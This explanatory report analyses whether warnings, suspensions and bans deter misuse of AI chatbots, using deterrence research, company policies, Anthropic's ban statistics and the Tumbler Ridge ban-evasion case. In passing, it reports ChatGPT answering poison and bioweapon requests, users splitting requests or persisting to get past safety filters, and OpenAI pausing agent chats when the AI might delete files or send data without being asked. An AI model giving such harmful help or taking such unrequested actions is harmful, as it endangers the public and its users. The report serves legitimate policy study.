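# Do warning notices deter people who misuse AI services?

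## What a warning is meant to do, and how to tell whether it worked

A warning notice tells a user that something they did appears to break a company's rules, but leaves their access unchanged. AI chatbot companies send these notices to people who, for example, ask for help with fraud or try to get round the safety filters, and social networks and internet providers were sending them long before. More severe measures are suspension, which removes access for a time, and a ban, which closes the account for good. It is still unclear whether these steps reduce the misuse of AI or mostly push it onto other accounts and other companies' services. No published study appears to measure what AI users do after a warning, so the useful evidence comes from fields with a longer record of warnings and small penalties, such as road traffic, copyright and social media.

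Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to write an email that poses as a bank and asks for the reader's password. The chatbot refuses, and the next day the person receives a warning. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, explains on its help pages that a warning means activity on the account may conflict with its policies. The warning alone does not suspend or close the account, and users who think it is a mistake can ask for a review. If the violations continue, OpenAI may restrict the account or close it permanently.

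A sanction ladder is a fixed series of responses that grow heavier with each violation. Many ladders use strikes, recorded violations that count towards the next sanction. France built a three-step ladder against illegal file sharing, and AI companies have their own rules. One reason to begin with a warning is that punishment is expensive. Nyborg and Telle (2004), in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*, describe a regulator with a limited budget. When few firms break the rules, it can afford to pursue them all, so its threats are credible. When many do, it can't, and breaking the rules becomes profitable. Either situation can sustain itself, and a run of honest mistakes can turn the first into the second. Warnings make that less likely, because the regulator drops the case if the violation stops and saves its money for firms that persist.

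The person who gets the notice about the bank email has roughly four options. They can stop, carry on more carefully (perhaps by splitting the request into innocent-looking pieces), move to a new account or another company's chatbot, or ignore the notice and do the same thing again. It is hard to tell whether warnings work because the first three look much the same to the company, which sees no further misuse on the account. Only people who ignore the warning reliably show up in its records.

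### Why a threat might work

The study of deterrence goes back to the eighteenth century, when Cesare Beccaria's *Of Crimes and Punishments* argued that a mild punishment people are sure to suffer impresses them more than a harsh one they hope to escape. Deterrence research still uses three properties of a punishment: its certainty (the probability that an offence leads to a sanction), its severity, and its swiftness (how soon it follows the offence).

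The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, put certainty and severity into a formula. An offence brings a person Y, and with probability p they get caught and pay a penalty worth f. The offence is then worth p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y) to them, where U is how much the person values a given amount. They offend if this exceeds what they could get by spending their time on something else. In this formula, certainty and severity can substitute for each other. A one-in-ten chance of losing $100 costs $10 on average, and so does a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10,000. Since catching people is the expensive part, Becker concluded that rare, heavy punishment is the cheaper way to deter, according to a summary by the University of Michigan Population Studies Center (2015) in a report on research that contradicts his view.

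Most of the evidence has gone against that conclusion. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a review of the research on police and prisons, finds that adding years to already long sentences has little or no deterrent effect, while putting more police on the street consistently reduces crime. He also narrows Beccaria's principle, arguing that the likelihood of getting caught is what deters. The certainty of punishment is a product of several probabilities (that the police catch the offender, that a prosecutor brings charges, that a court convicts, that the sentence actually punishes), and nearly all of the evidence concerns the first. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises a 2013 essay by Nagin, calls the chance of being caught "vastly more effective" as a deterrent than even draconian punishment.

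The same multiplication applies to a chatbot. Suppose a filter catches half of all bad requests and the company acts on one in five of those. Each bad request then has a one-in-ten chance of leading to action. Someone who makes ten such requests has about a 65% chance of hearing from the company, if the risks are independent. So certainty can be quite high for someone who misuses a service every day but low for someone who does it once.

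Certainty alone is not enough, though. Nagin discusses a randomised trial in which courts threatened people who had not paid their fines with a short spell in jail. The threat was close to certain, and people paid. He notes that the researchers called the result "the miracle of the cells", not the miracle of certainty, and takes this as a reminder that the consequence must be unpleasant as well as certain. It needn't be severe. But a ban from a free account that the user can replace in ten minutes may not be unpleasant enough, however reliably the company catches people.

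### What a notice can add

A bare warning looks useless under Becker's formula because it carries no penalty. In an abstract titled *Do administrative agency warnings encourage compliance with the law?*, posted by the consumer group Public Citizen, the law scholar Delcianna Winders writes that economic models of enforcement suggest warnings have no role in motivating compliance. Government agencies rely on them anyway, and she calls the published data on whether they work "virtually non-existent".

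The answer to the puzzle is that people do not know the real value of p. Someone who has never heard from OpenAI may assume that nobody is looking, and a notice is good evidence that a person or a program is. On a sanction ladder, it also brings the next, heavier step closer, so the recipient's estimates of both p and f go up. Criminologists dispute how closely people's beliefs about risk follow the actual risk. *Arrested Development*, a critique of the field, points out that several studies looked for a link and found none, and criticizes prominent reviewers, including Nagin, for brushing these results aside. If the critics are right, quietly improving a detection system will not deter many people, whereas a notice at least reaches the person whose beliefs it is meant to change.

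The best evidence for this kind of learning comes from speeding tickets in Říčany, a town outside Prague. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) uses automated camera records of more than a million cars over several years, including rides within the speed limit. The cameras triggered a ticket at 14 km/h over the limit, and the study compares cars just above that line with cars just below it. After a ticket, the share of rides above the limit fell from 30% to 20%, and the chance of a further ticket fell by 70%. The effect persisted two years later. At a higher speed the fine rose from about $40 to $85, but the larger fine made little further difference.

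The fines in Říčany did not rise with repeated offences, so a driver who already knew the odds of being caught had no reason to change after paying one. Drivers changed because they had learned something from the ticket. Most simply drove more slowly, without working out that the cameras tolerated 13 km/h over the limit. Repeat offenders, by contrast, slowed down a little after the first ticket, got a second, and then slowed down again, as if testing how fast they could go without being fined.

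Swiftness seems to matter less than Beccaria thought. In a later study of the same town, *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, Dušek and Traxler (2024) randomised the order in which officials processed 11,250 tickets, so that some went out within four days and others typically after two to four weeks. Drivers slowed down just as much either way, which the criminologists and economists they surveyed had not expected. Sending a ticket early still helps, because the driver slows down sooner.

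These results resemble the AI case in some ways, since detection was automatic, individuals received a notice, and the stakes were modest. But there are two important differences. The drivers paid a fine, while a warned chatbot user pays nothing. The drivers also could not easily go elsewhere, because avoiding the monitored roads took a lot of time and the tickets followed the number plate, whereas switching to another chatbot takes about a minute. Studies also disagree somewhat about how long such effects last. In Finland, where fines depend on income once a driver is more than 20 km/h over the limit, Kaila (2026), in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, found that larger fines reduced reoffending, but only briefly. The two findings may be compatible, because Kaila compared larger fines with smaller ones, while the lasting effect in Říčany came from getting a ticket at all.

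### Who gets deterred, and by what

The discussion so far has been about a notice's effect on the person who receives it, which criminologists call specific deterrence. General deterrence is the effect on everyone else who knows that the company sends warnings and bans people. A ban might not stop the person banned, who returns the next day under another name, but still persuade many others not to try. A private email might stop its recipient, but it won't deter anyone else unless they hear about it. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) applies the distinction to social networks and counts among the "others" both people who have never spread falsehoods and people who have done so without any penalty. The second group mostly learns that spreading falsehoods goes unpunished.

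Warnings can also work by means other than fear, because some people did not know the rule they broke. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lets many first-time violators remove a strike by completing a short lesson on the policy they broke, and it asks them what happened. In Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025), nearly half of the Facebook users who answered chose "I didn't know the rule", and over 35% said that the company had misunderstood their post. Both answers are convenient for people who have just received a strike, so the true shares may well be lower. Even so, a warning to someone who really didn't know the rule mainly informs them, and the prospect of punishment may matter little.

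Other people know and accept the rule but aren't thinking about it at that moment, and a notice can interrupt them. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026), a study of messages on the dark web, describes automated warnings as working partly by interrupting the behaviour and prompting people to reflect.

The best notice depends on which of these is going on. If people lack information, the notice should name the exact rule and say what they did wrong, and one notice should be enough. If they need a reminder, it has to appear at the moment of temptation, perhaps every time. If they respond only to risk, the useful thing for them to know is that the company noticed, and more detail can do harm. A notice that gives the exact phrase that set off the filter helps a fraudster as much as it helps an honest novelist. Dušek and Traxler suggest that drivers slowed down as much as they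 did partly because they did not know where the threshold was.

### When a warning backfires

Vague notices can also do harm, and the criminologist Lawrence Sherman offers the main theory of why. Sherman (1993), in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, started from the finding that the same sanction reduces offending in some studies, increases it in others and has no effect in others. He defined defiance as an increase in later offending that comes from "a proud, shameless reaction" to a sanction. According to Bouffard and Piquero (2010), in *Defiance Theory and Life Course Explanations of Persistent Offending*, defiance requires four conditions together: the person sees the sanction as unfair, has weak ties to those who impose it or to the community behind them, feels that it brands them as a bad person instead of condemning the act, and refuses to admit the shame it causes them. If the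 ties are strong, a sanction that seems unfair should still deter a person who accepts the shame, but should have no effect on one who denies it.

Bouffard and Piquero tested this on 212 men born in 1945 who grew up in Philadelphia and had at least one contact with the police. They call the support for the theory promising, but the sample is small and the measures are rough. They counted a man as denying shame if he said he feared nothing after his first encounter with the police, which could just as well describe a man with nothing to be ashamed of.

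Still, the theory might carry over to AI services. A writer who broke no rule could get a warning about violence because of a murder scene. They would think this false positive unfair, and they have no particular loyalty to the company. If the notice also reads like an accusation, most of Sherman's conditions are met, and the writer may start looking for ways round the filter when they otherwise would not have. On the other hand, an automated email that nobody else sees may not produce much shame to deny. Nobody has tested the theory on AI users, and it grew out of encounters with police and courts, where the stakes are higher and people deal with a human being.

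Researchers disagree about how common defiance is. John Braithwaite (2018), another criminologist, thinks it outweighs deterrence under most conditions, and would use deterrence only after milder approaches have failed. Sherman added a complication for ladders, which is that a sanction can increase compliance in the community in general while reducing it among the people punished. A company could therefore be right to keep its policy even if its most persistent abusers get worse.

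### Why a low repeat rate proves little

The figure companies most often have is the repeat rate, the share of warned users they catch again within a stated period. When Facebook changed its penalties to give users more explanations and fewer early restrictions, its vice president of content policy, Monika Bickert (2023), wrote in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* that nearly 80% of users with few strikes went at least 60 days without breaking the rules again. She concluded that most people "respond well to a warning and explanation".

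It may be true, but the number does not establish it. Bickert gave no figure for similar people who got no warning, and many of them would presumably have stopped too, since people sometimes break a rule once out of curiosity or anger. Also, "did not violate again" means only that Facebook did not catch them again on the same account.

Suppose a chatbot company warns 1,000 accounts and flags 200 of them again within two months. On Bickert's reading, that is an 80% success rate. But if the company had also tracked 1,000 similar accounts without warning them and flagged 300 of those again, 700 would have stopped without a warning. The warnings would then have reduced the share of accounts flagged again by only 10 percentage points, from 30% to 20%.

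Now suppose that 60 of the warned users moved to new accounts that nobody linked to the old ones, and kept misusing the service. They count among the 800 successes, but the real number who carried on is 260, so the gain shrinks from 10 points to 4. If another 40 kept their accounts and learned to phrase their requests so that the filter missed them, then 300 carried on in each group and the warning achieved nothing, though the company would still record an improvement of a third.

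The correction can also go the other way. Some people in the unwarned group will open second accounts for reasons unrelated to warnings. If 20 of them did so and continued their misuse there, the 4 points would go back up to 6. A company may also watch an account more closely after warning its owner. It will then catch a larger share of warned users' misuse, and the warning will look less effective than it is.

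The 60 users who moved are a case of displacement, misuse that shifts to another account, service or method instead of stopping. If a banned user comes back through another account, that is ban evasion. Displacement is not inevitable. Nagin reports on nine evaluations of "hot spots" policing, in which police concentrate on the few street corners that produce most of the crime. Seven found significant reductions, and there was no sign that much crime had moved nearby. Some studies even found that it fell in the surrounding streets. Those researchers could count crimes in the next street, but a chatbot company can't count what its former users ask of a competitor. A company that cares only about its own service would also see a user who leaves as a success. *Who, Why, and How* (2026), a study of what users do after moderators remove their posts, found a similar pattern for the most serious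 violations, where messages could get people to stop taking part but could not readily bring them back as rule-abiding users.

### What different studies can show

A randomised trial is the best way to account for people who would have stopped anyway. The company would pick half of its first-time violators by lottery, send them the notice, and record what both halves do next. With enough users, the two halves would differ only in the notice, so any difference in what they do afterwards would be its effect. Police researchers ran a trial like this in Minneapolis. They doubled patrols at a random selection of crime hot spots, and total crime calls there fell by 6% to 13% relative to the other hot spots. Such a trial still misses users who hide, unless somebody links accounts to people. It is also a poor measure of general deterrence, because users in both halves know that the company sends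 warnings. And a company might reasonably be reluctant to leave dangerous users unwarned. It could instead vary the wording, though that would show only which message works better.

If a lottery isn't possible, the usual substitute is a difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose a company starts sending warnings in one country but not in its neighbour. Flagged requests fall from 50 to 35 per 1,000 users in the country with warnings, and from 48 to 43 in the other. Since some of the fall would probably have happened anyway, the estimated effect of the warnings is a drop of 15 minus 5, or 10 per 1,000. This assumes that the two countries would otherwise have followed the same trend, which nobody can check directly, although similar trends in earlier years make it more believable. One study that Nagin cites used this approach to assess a scheme for longer gun sentences in Richmond, Virginia.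 It compared the city with others whose homicide rates had been moving in the same way, and found no apparent effect from the threat of longer sentences.

The method from Říčany would suit AI companies too. Many filters give each request a score. If a company warns everyone above a cutoff, it can compare people just above it with people just below it, who are nearly the same apart from the notice. This gives a credible estimate of how the notice affects borderline cases, but not the worst offenders, whose scores are far above the cutoff.

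A before-and-after count needs no comparison group, but it is by far the weakest of the four. People get a warning when their behaviour is at its worst, so on average it would improve afterwards even if they never read the notice. Anything else that changed in the same month, such as a stricter filter or a new model, can also affect the count. The count can show whether the problem is growing or shrinking, but not why.

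AI companies publish even less. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals, and reversed 42,000 bans. These figures do not include how many of the banned users it had warned beforehand or how many came back.

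## How AI companies warn, restrict and ban users

Before OpenAI can warn the person who asked ChatGPT for an email that pretends to be from a bank, its software has to detect the request. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, automated tools scan what users type and upload, and what the chatbot writes back. If the tools find a problem, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and it may stop the user from sharing the chat. At this stage it bans accounts only in very few circumstances, for "egregious behavior".

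OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post about violence, lists detection tools that include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as harmless and possibly dangerous), blocklists, and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known illegal images by their digital fingerprints. Trained reviewers then read the flagged conversation in context, look for patterns over time, and either dismiss the case, pass it on for closer study or act on it. It is less clear whether a person reads every flagged request on other subjects, because OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), which covers all kinds of violation, says only that the company's team "may review" flagged content.

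OpenAI chooses a sanction based on how severe the violation is, what the law requires and whether the user has done it before. This is less rigid than a three-strikes rule, and OpenAI's help page on warnings doesn't give a number of warnings after which an account closes. Some warnings set a deadline, and OpenAI may close the account if the problem continues past it. Deadlines make more sense for developers who have to fix a faulty app than for someone who wrote a fake bank email and can only change their own conduct.

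This vagueness could strengthen or weaken deterrence. Users who don't know how many chances they have left may stop sooner, much as the drivers in Říčany seem to have slowed down partly because they didn't know the cameras' threshold. But users who have ignored one warning without consequence could conclude that the next one won't be enforced either.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced two steps milder than a ban for users who appear to be fixating on violence. ChatGPT will be able to end the chat, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such chats (Reuters, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, 2026). Unlike a warning, a pause takes away the user's access. Paused users may also be less likely than banned ones to open another account, because they expect to get theirs back.

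The last step is permanent closure. The user can appeal through a link in the notice, or through a web form if they can't open the email. OpenAI asks for the account's ID, an explanation of why the closure was a mistake and the dates of any suspected use by someone else. Appealing carries a small risk, since the company reserves the right to act against people who misuse the complaints process, for example by filing plainly unfounded notices.

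Anthropic's published policy has fewer enforcement steps. The company warns users when it believes their prompts violate its usage policy, and it may ban an account for repeated violations, for breaches of its terms of service, or because the user created it from a location where Claude is not offered. Banned users can appeal by logging in to the banned account and filling out a form, while users who dispute a warning have to send an email. Most banned users can still export their conversations, although the type of violation may limit what they can export.

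A ban hurts less when users can keep their data, but how much it hurts also varies widely between people. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *My account was permanently deactivated after a single blocked search*, a user describes losing an account about four years old, with hundreds of conversations and ownership of a workspace that colleagues used. Nobody has verified the story, but any long-standing user would face similar losses. A fraudster who signed up yesterday loses almost nothing. So a ban probably hurts people with a lot of honest use to protect more than those who opened an account only to misuse it.

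### Who gets no warning

Some violations lead to a ban without a warning. When OpenAI finds what it considers a bannable offence, it aims to cut off access immediately, and it may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It says it has a zero-tolerance policy on using ChatGPT to help commit violence. A user who is only warned could repeat the misuse, and a company may not want to take that risk if someone could die as a result.

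Warnings also make little sense for organised groups. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose users posed as Americans and wrote posts criticising American data centres. OpenAI banned the whole cluster. A warning to one account would have alerted the operators and given them time to move the work elsewhere.

OpenAI seems to have changed how it handles child sexual abuse material. *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (OpenAI, 2025) said the company bans anyone who tries to generate or upload such material and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for these reports. By November 2026, OpenAI's help pages referred to warnings and temporary suspensions in this area. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations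 Could End Accounts* also reports that ChatGPT may warn people who seek such material, with permanent removal for repeated violations. Perhaps OpenAI warns people who only ask for the material and still immediately bans those who upload it. It may also have come to think that a warning does more good than a ban for some of these users.

When a company bans a user, it may also notify someone else, such as the police or a parent. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) quotes OpenAI's own count of more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, without a breakdown. The company promised stronger safety measures after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports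 that OpenAI had banned the suspect the previous June without telling the police. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* describes one of the later measures. OpenAI notifies parents when it bans their teenager, which may well be a stronger sanction for a sixteen-year-old than losing access to the chatbot.

A court can order a company to keep a ban in place. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account locked until a further hearing in May (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). His former girlfriend had sued the company, alleging that he had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions.

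On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT since the summer of 2025 how to make poisons and biological weapons. According to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), ChatGPT answered some of them patiently, at a level a high-school student could follow, and experts in biology and terrorism later judged some of the exchanges "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons, and that it refers such cases to the police when it considers the danger credible.

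Pearl writes that OpenAI banned the users, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that it suspended their accounts, which might mean that some of them regained access. The Decoder adds that executives reportedly told staff the models should not refuse too often because they feared blocking health researchers.

Any warning, restriction or ban could have had only a limited effect here because the chatbot had already answered. Closing an account only prevents follow-up questions on that account. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) also mentions research in which persistent users got past the safety filters of major chatbots in about five turns of conversation, so a banned user might have needed little effort to get answers from a competitor. Many of the hundreds of users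 were probably curious or testing the filters, and a ban without a referral treats them the same as the few who may have intended harm.

The newspaper story may have deterred more people than the bans did, because bans are private, while everyone who read the story learned that OpenAI can see such requests and acts on them. Unfortunately, readers also learned that ChatGPT had answered the requests.

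### When the customer is another company

Many people use Claude or GPT models through other businesses' apps, without visiting Anthropic's or OpenAI's websites. A business connects its app to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The user's requests then reach the AI company through that business.

Anthropic warns API customers when violating behaviour across their whole account reaches certain thresholds. Suppose a homework app has 50,000 pupils and 20 keep trying to get sexual content out of it. Any warning goes to the app's owner, and the pupils find out only if the owner tells them. Anthropic's help page does not give the thresholds or specify whether they depend on the number of violations or on their share of all requests. If Anthropic counts violations, a large customer will reach the threshold sooner than a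 small one with equally well-behaved users.

AI companies also ask their API customers to set up escalating penalties for their own users. Anthropic suggests that these customers require people to sign up, make sure they understand the permitted uses, and "warn, throttle, or suspend" those who repeatedly break the rules (throttling means slowing the service down or limiting how much someone can use it). It also suggests giving each person an ID and, if the customer agrees, sending a hashed version with each request. The hash is a scrambled code that stays the same for each person without revealing who they are. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends similar identifiers, partly because they make it less likely that one person's misuse will disrupt access for the whole organisation. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* also tells developers to show a warning to people who try to get child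 abuse material.

When someone tries to generate or upload such material through a developer's app, OpenAI first tells the developer and gives them the chance to ban the person. If the developer fails to fix a persistent pattern, OpenAI bans the developer. This puts pressure on the party best placed to reach the user, but it may also lead developers to ban people they would otherwise have warned, especially if their whole business depends on access to the model. The person can also take the same request to another app built on the same model. If the two developers use different identifiers, the AI company may be unable to tell that it is the same person.

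A company can punish repeat violations more heavily only if it keeps a record of earlier ones. Some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI keeps none of their content. OpenAI has previewed a system for these customers called Private Safety Processing, which it says can analyse content that stays in storage the customer controls, discard it afterwards, and keep only narrowly defined signals of abuse. If the system works as described, OpenAI could count repeated violations without keeping the conversations.

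### Restrictions short of a ban

Companies can make the service more cautious for a user, a step between refusing one request and closing an account. Anthropic may temporarily apply "enhanced safety filters" to users who repeatedly break its rules, according to its *Our Approach to User Safety*. These are more sensitive versions of its usual detection models, and Anthropic removes them after a period with few or no violations. It admits that its safety features sometimes flag harmless content and miss harmful content.

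Applying a stricter filter to users after a warning makes it harder to measure whether they misuse the service less. Suppose a user makes ten forbidden requests a month and the ordinary filter catches half of them, so the company records five. After a warning, the user cuts back to seven, but the stricter filter catches 70% of them, so the company still records about five. Misuse has fallen by 30%, but the company's records show almost no change.

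A more sensitive filter will presumably also flag more harmless text. If the company judges improvement by what that same filter flags, a crime novelist could stay restricted for a long time without doing anything wrong. Much depends on details that Anthropic has not specified, such as how many violations count as few.

OpenAI similarly uses information from earlier chats. In May 2026 it described short notes called safety summaries, which carry relevant warning signs from one conversation into the next, so that a request that looks harmless alone can look different in light of an earlier one. This partly counters users who split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, at least if they do it on one account. Under the October 2026 changes, if recent chats contain signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will also give more conservative answers about information that people could misuse.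 OpenAI is working to extend the same limits to users it believes are under 18, even when their chats contain no such signs, so the limits are not a punishment for those users.

A company can also pass a risky request to a weaker model, so that the user still gets an answer. Like a stricter filter, this reduces what a person can do with the service whether or not it changes what they want to do. It can't deter people who never notice it, but it gives persistent abusers less to learn from. A blocked reply shows them that they have hit the filter, whereas a mediocre answer doesn't necessarily mean that their request was flagged.

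In October 2026, Anthropic added a rule against repeated, needless cruelty towards its models. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reports that Claude's ability to end an abusive conversation will remain the main way of enforcing the rule, and that the policy's wording does not explicitly mention bans. Ending the chat is a swift and certain sanction, but a very mild one.

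Some chats are interrupted because of the AI's conduct rather than as a sanction on the user. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that the company sometimes pauses conversations with its Astra models when it detects that the AI may have misread the user's instructions, for instance before deleting files or sending sensitive data. Someone who has heard that ChatGPT ends chats with dangerous people might still take the pause as an accusation.

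### Reading the ban counts

Anthropic is unusually open about how many accounts it bans, and has published totals for four half-year periods. The last row of the table repeats the 2026 figures from the end of the previous section. The percentages are calculated from Anthropic's rounded numbers.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
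|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The 3.3% for late 2025 covers only people who appealed, so it can't be used as the error rate for all bans. About 1.4 million accounts banned in that period had no appeal. Some of their owners knew why Anthropic had banned them. Others may have done nothing wrong but never saw the notice, or found it easier to open a new account or switch to a competitor. If only 1% of the accounts without an appeal belonged to innocent people, that would add about 14,000 mistaken bans, eight times the number that Anthropic reversed.

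Anthropic reversed 0.12% of all its bans, but the share of bans that were mistaken could be higher or lower. If every reversal corrected a mistake, 0.12% would be the minimum, but reviewers may also give guilty users another chance or reject appeals from innocent ones. The figure is also slightly imprecise because some appeals decided in one half-year presumably concern bans from the previous one.

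The jump in 2026 is harder to interpret because the totals fit several explanations. Bans rose almost eightfold and reversals almost twenty-five-fold, while the share of banned users who appealed stayed at about 3.5%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, become more willing to reverse bans, or begun to ban more people for reasons that are easy to clear up, such as a wrongly detected location.

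The totals also do not measure misuse. A student who signs up from a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and then uses it for chemistry homework, can add one to the count, just as a romance scammer can. A scammer with fifty accounts can add fifty. Anthropic's description of what it counts has also changed. Its reports for late 2024 and early 2025 described enforcement against users who had violated the usage policy, whereas Anthropic (2026) also listed its consumer and commercial terms and its policy on supported regions. Either the count became broader or the company began to describe the same count more fully. If it became broader, some of the doubling between the two halves of 2025 did not come from harmful requests.

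More bans could mean more users, more misuse or better detection. To distinguish between these, a company would have to publish its number of active accounts and break the bans down by reason.

No AI company appears to have published the most useful number for judging warnings, the share of warned users who break the rules again, or even the number of warnings it sends. Facebook's figure for warned users proves little, but AI companies do not seem to offer even that. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which would be a natural place for such a figure.

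### Notices that go unseen or frighten the wrong people

A warning can't deter someone who never reads it. OpenAI's help page has instructions for people who lost access to their account but received no email, so the company evidently expects this to happen. In a thread on its forum, *What is the logic behind the account suspension?*, one participant sympathises with a user who apparently received no notification. Messages also land in spam folders, or go to an address that someone created only to sign up. No figures are available on how often this happens, but every unread warning makes escalating sanctions less effective, because the user believes the next sanction is the first.

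Other users see the notice but can't tell what they did wrong. The University of Chicago describes a study, led by the doctoral student Lan Gao, that examined the published policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about how such tools moderate content. The policies mostly made clear what was forbidden, but companies often buried the guidance in terms of service, FAQs and support pages, and few explained exactly how to appeal. Users complained of generic explanations and very slow appeals. They reported that identical requests could get different results, sometimes apparently depending on the account.

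Some of the posts came from people who said they had been deterred from legitimate use. Writers of historical and fantasy fiction ran into blocks on violence, and one user had stopped using the tool because they were "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings".

The study can't show how common this is, because people who post on Reddit about moderation mostly have a grievance. Users in the same posts generally agreed that the tools effectively blocked obviously malicious content, such as scams.

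*False-Positive Deactivation & Instant Appeal Auto-Rejection Bug*, a forum post by an Australian ChatGPT user, describes a harsher version of the novelist's problem. The user says they used ChatGPT to co-write erotic fiction in which every character was at least 22. They say OpenAI closed their account without warning under its rules on child abuse material and rejected their appeal almost at once. The post is one person's unverified claim, and a guilty person might write the same thing. If it is true, though, the immediate ban denied the user a chance to explain before losing the account. Skipping the warning makes sense when the detection is right, but it makes each false positive much more harmful.

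Gao and her colleagues recommend clearer rules, more meaningful explanations, published lists of banned terms, and "soft moderation", in which a company warns people instead of blocking them. Better explanations would let a novelist, for example, see which scene had caused the problem. Publishing banned terms is harder to decide on, because it would also help fraudsters. A company could instead name the rule and quote the passage in question after a first violation by an account with a long history of ordinary use, and say less to a new account that has sent only suspicious requests. That would give most honest users the explanation they need, although a patient abuser could build up an ordinary history first.

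## Banned AI users who came back

Some people open new accounts after an AI company closes their old ones. OpenAI acknowledged this in its September 2025 post on child sexual exploitation and wrote that its investigators watch for banned users who try to return. It gave no figures, and no AI company appears to have published an estimate of how common ban evasion is. The public evidence consists of a few cases that someone had a strong reason to investigate. The best-known case involves one user and came to light only after a mass shooting.

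### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a town in northern British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home and then six people at the local secondary school, before shooting herself. The six were five students and an educational assistant, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026).

OpenAI contacted the police after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. On 26 February O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained its earlier decisions in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account, and human reviewers had considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer her to the police, because the reviewers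 had not found "credible and imminent planning" of violence. The company considered alerting the Canadian authorities at the time, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026), a news report that a Maryland state agency reposted.

She also had a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting people who open new accounts after a ban for violence, but it missed this one. The company found the account only after the police released her name, and then passed it to the police. O'Leary did not say when the account was opened or how it was used, so outsiders can't tell whether it contained anything that should have led to another ban.

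O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found the account today. Some months before the letter, the company had loosened its referral criteria, so that a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack. She did not say when the criteria changed or mention any review of accounts closed under the older ones. If the change came before the shooting, such a review might have alerted the police to this account in time.

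In the letter, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, point distressed users to local help, and keep improving its referral criteria. It also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, starting with the most dangerous, and to regularly reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) focuses on the second account, which has since been central to public criticism of the company.

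Families of seven people killed or injured in the shooting sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. On 2 September, thirty people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed their own complaints. All the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have told the police. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the families also accuse the company of aiding and abetting the shooting. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat to real people in June 2025 and recommended calling the police. According to the September complaints, the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled them.

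OpenAI denies this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision, and that political and public relations considerations played no role. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. On 18 September OpenAI asked the American court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province's premier, David Eby, had already accused the company of walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). Four days after that request, the province also sued OpenAI (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

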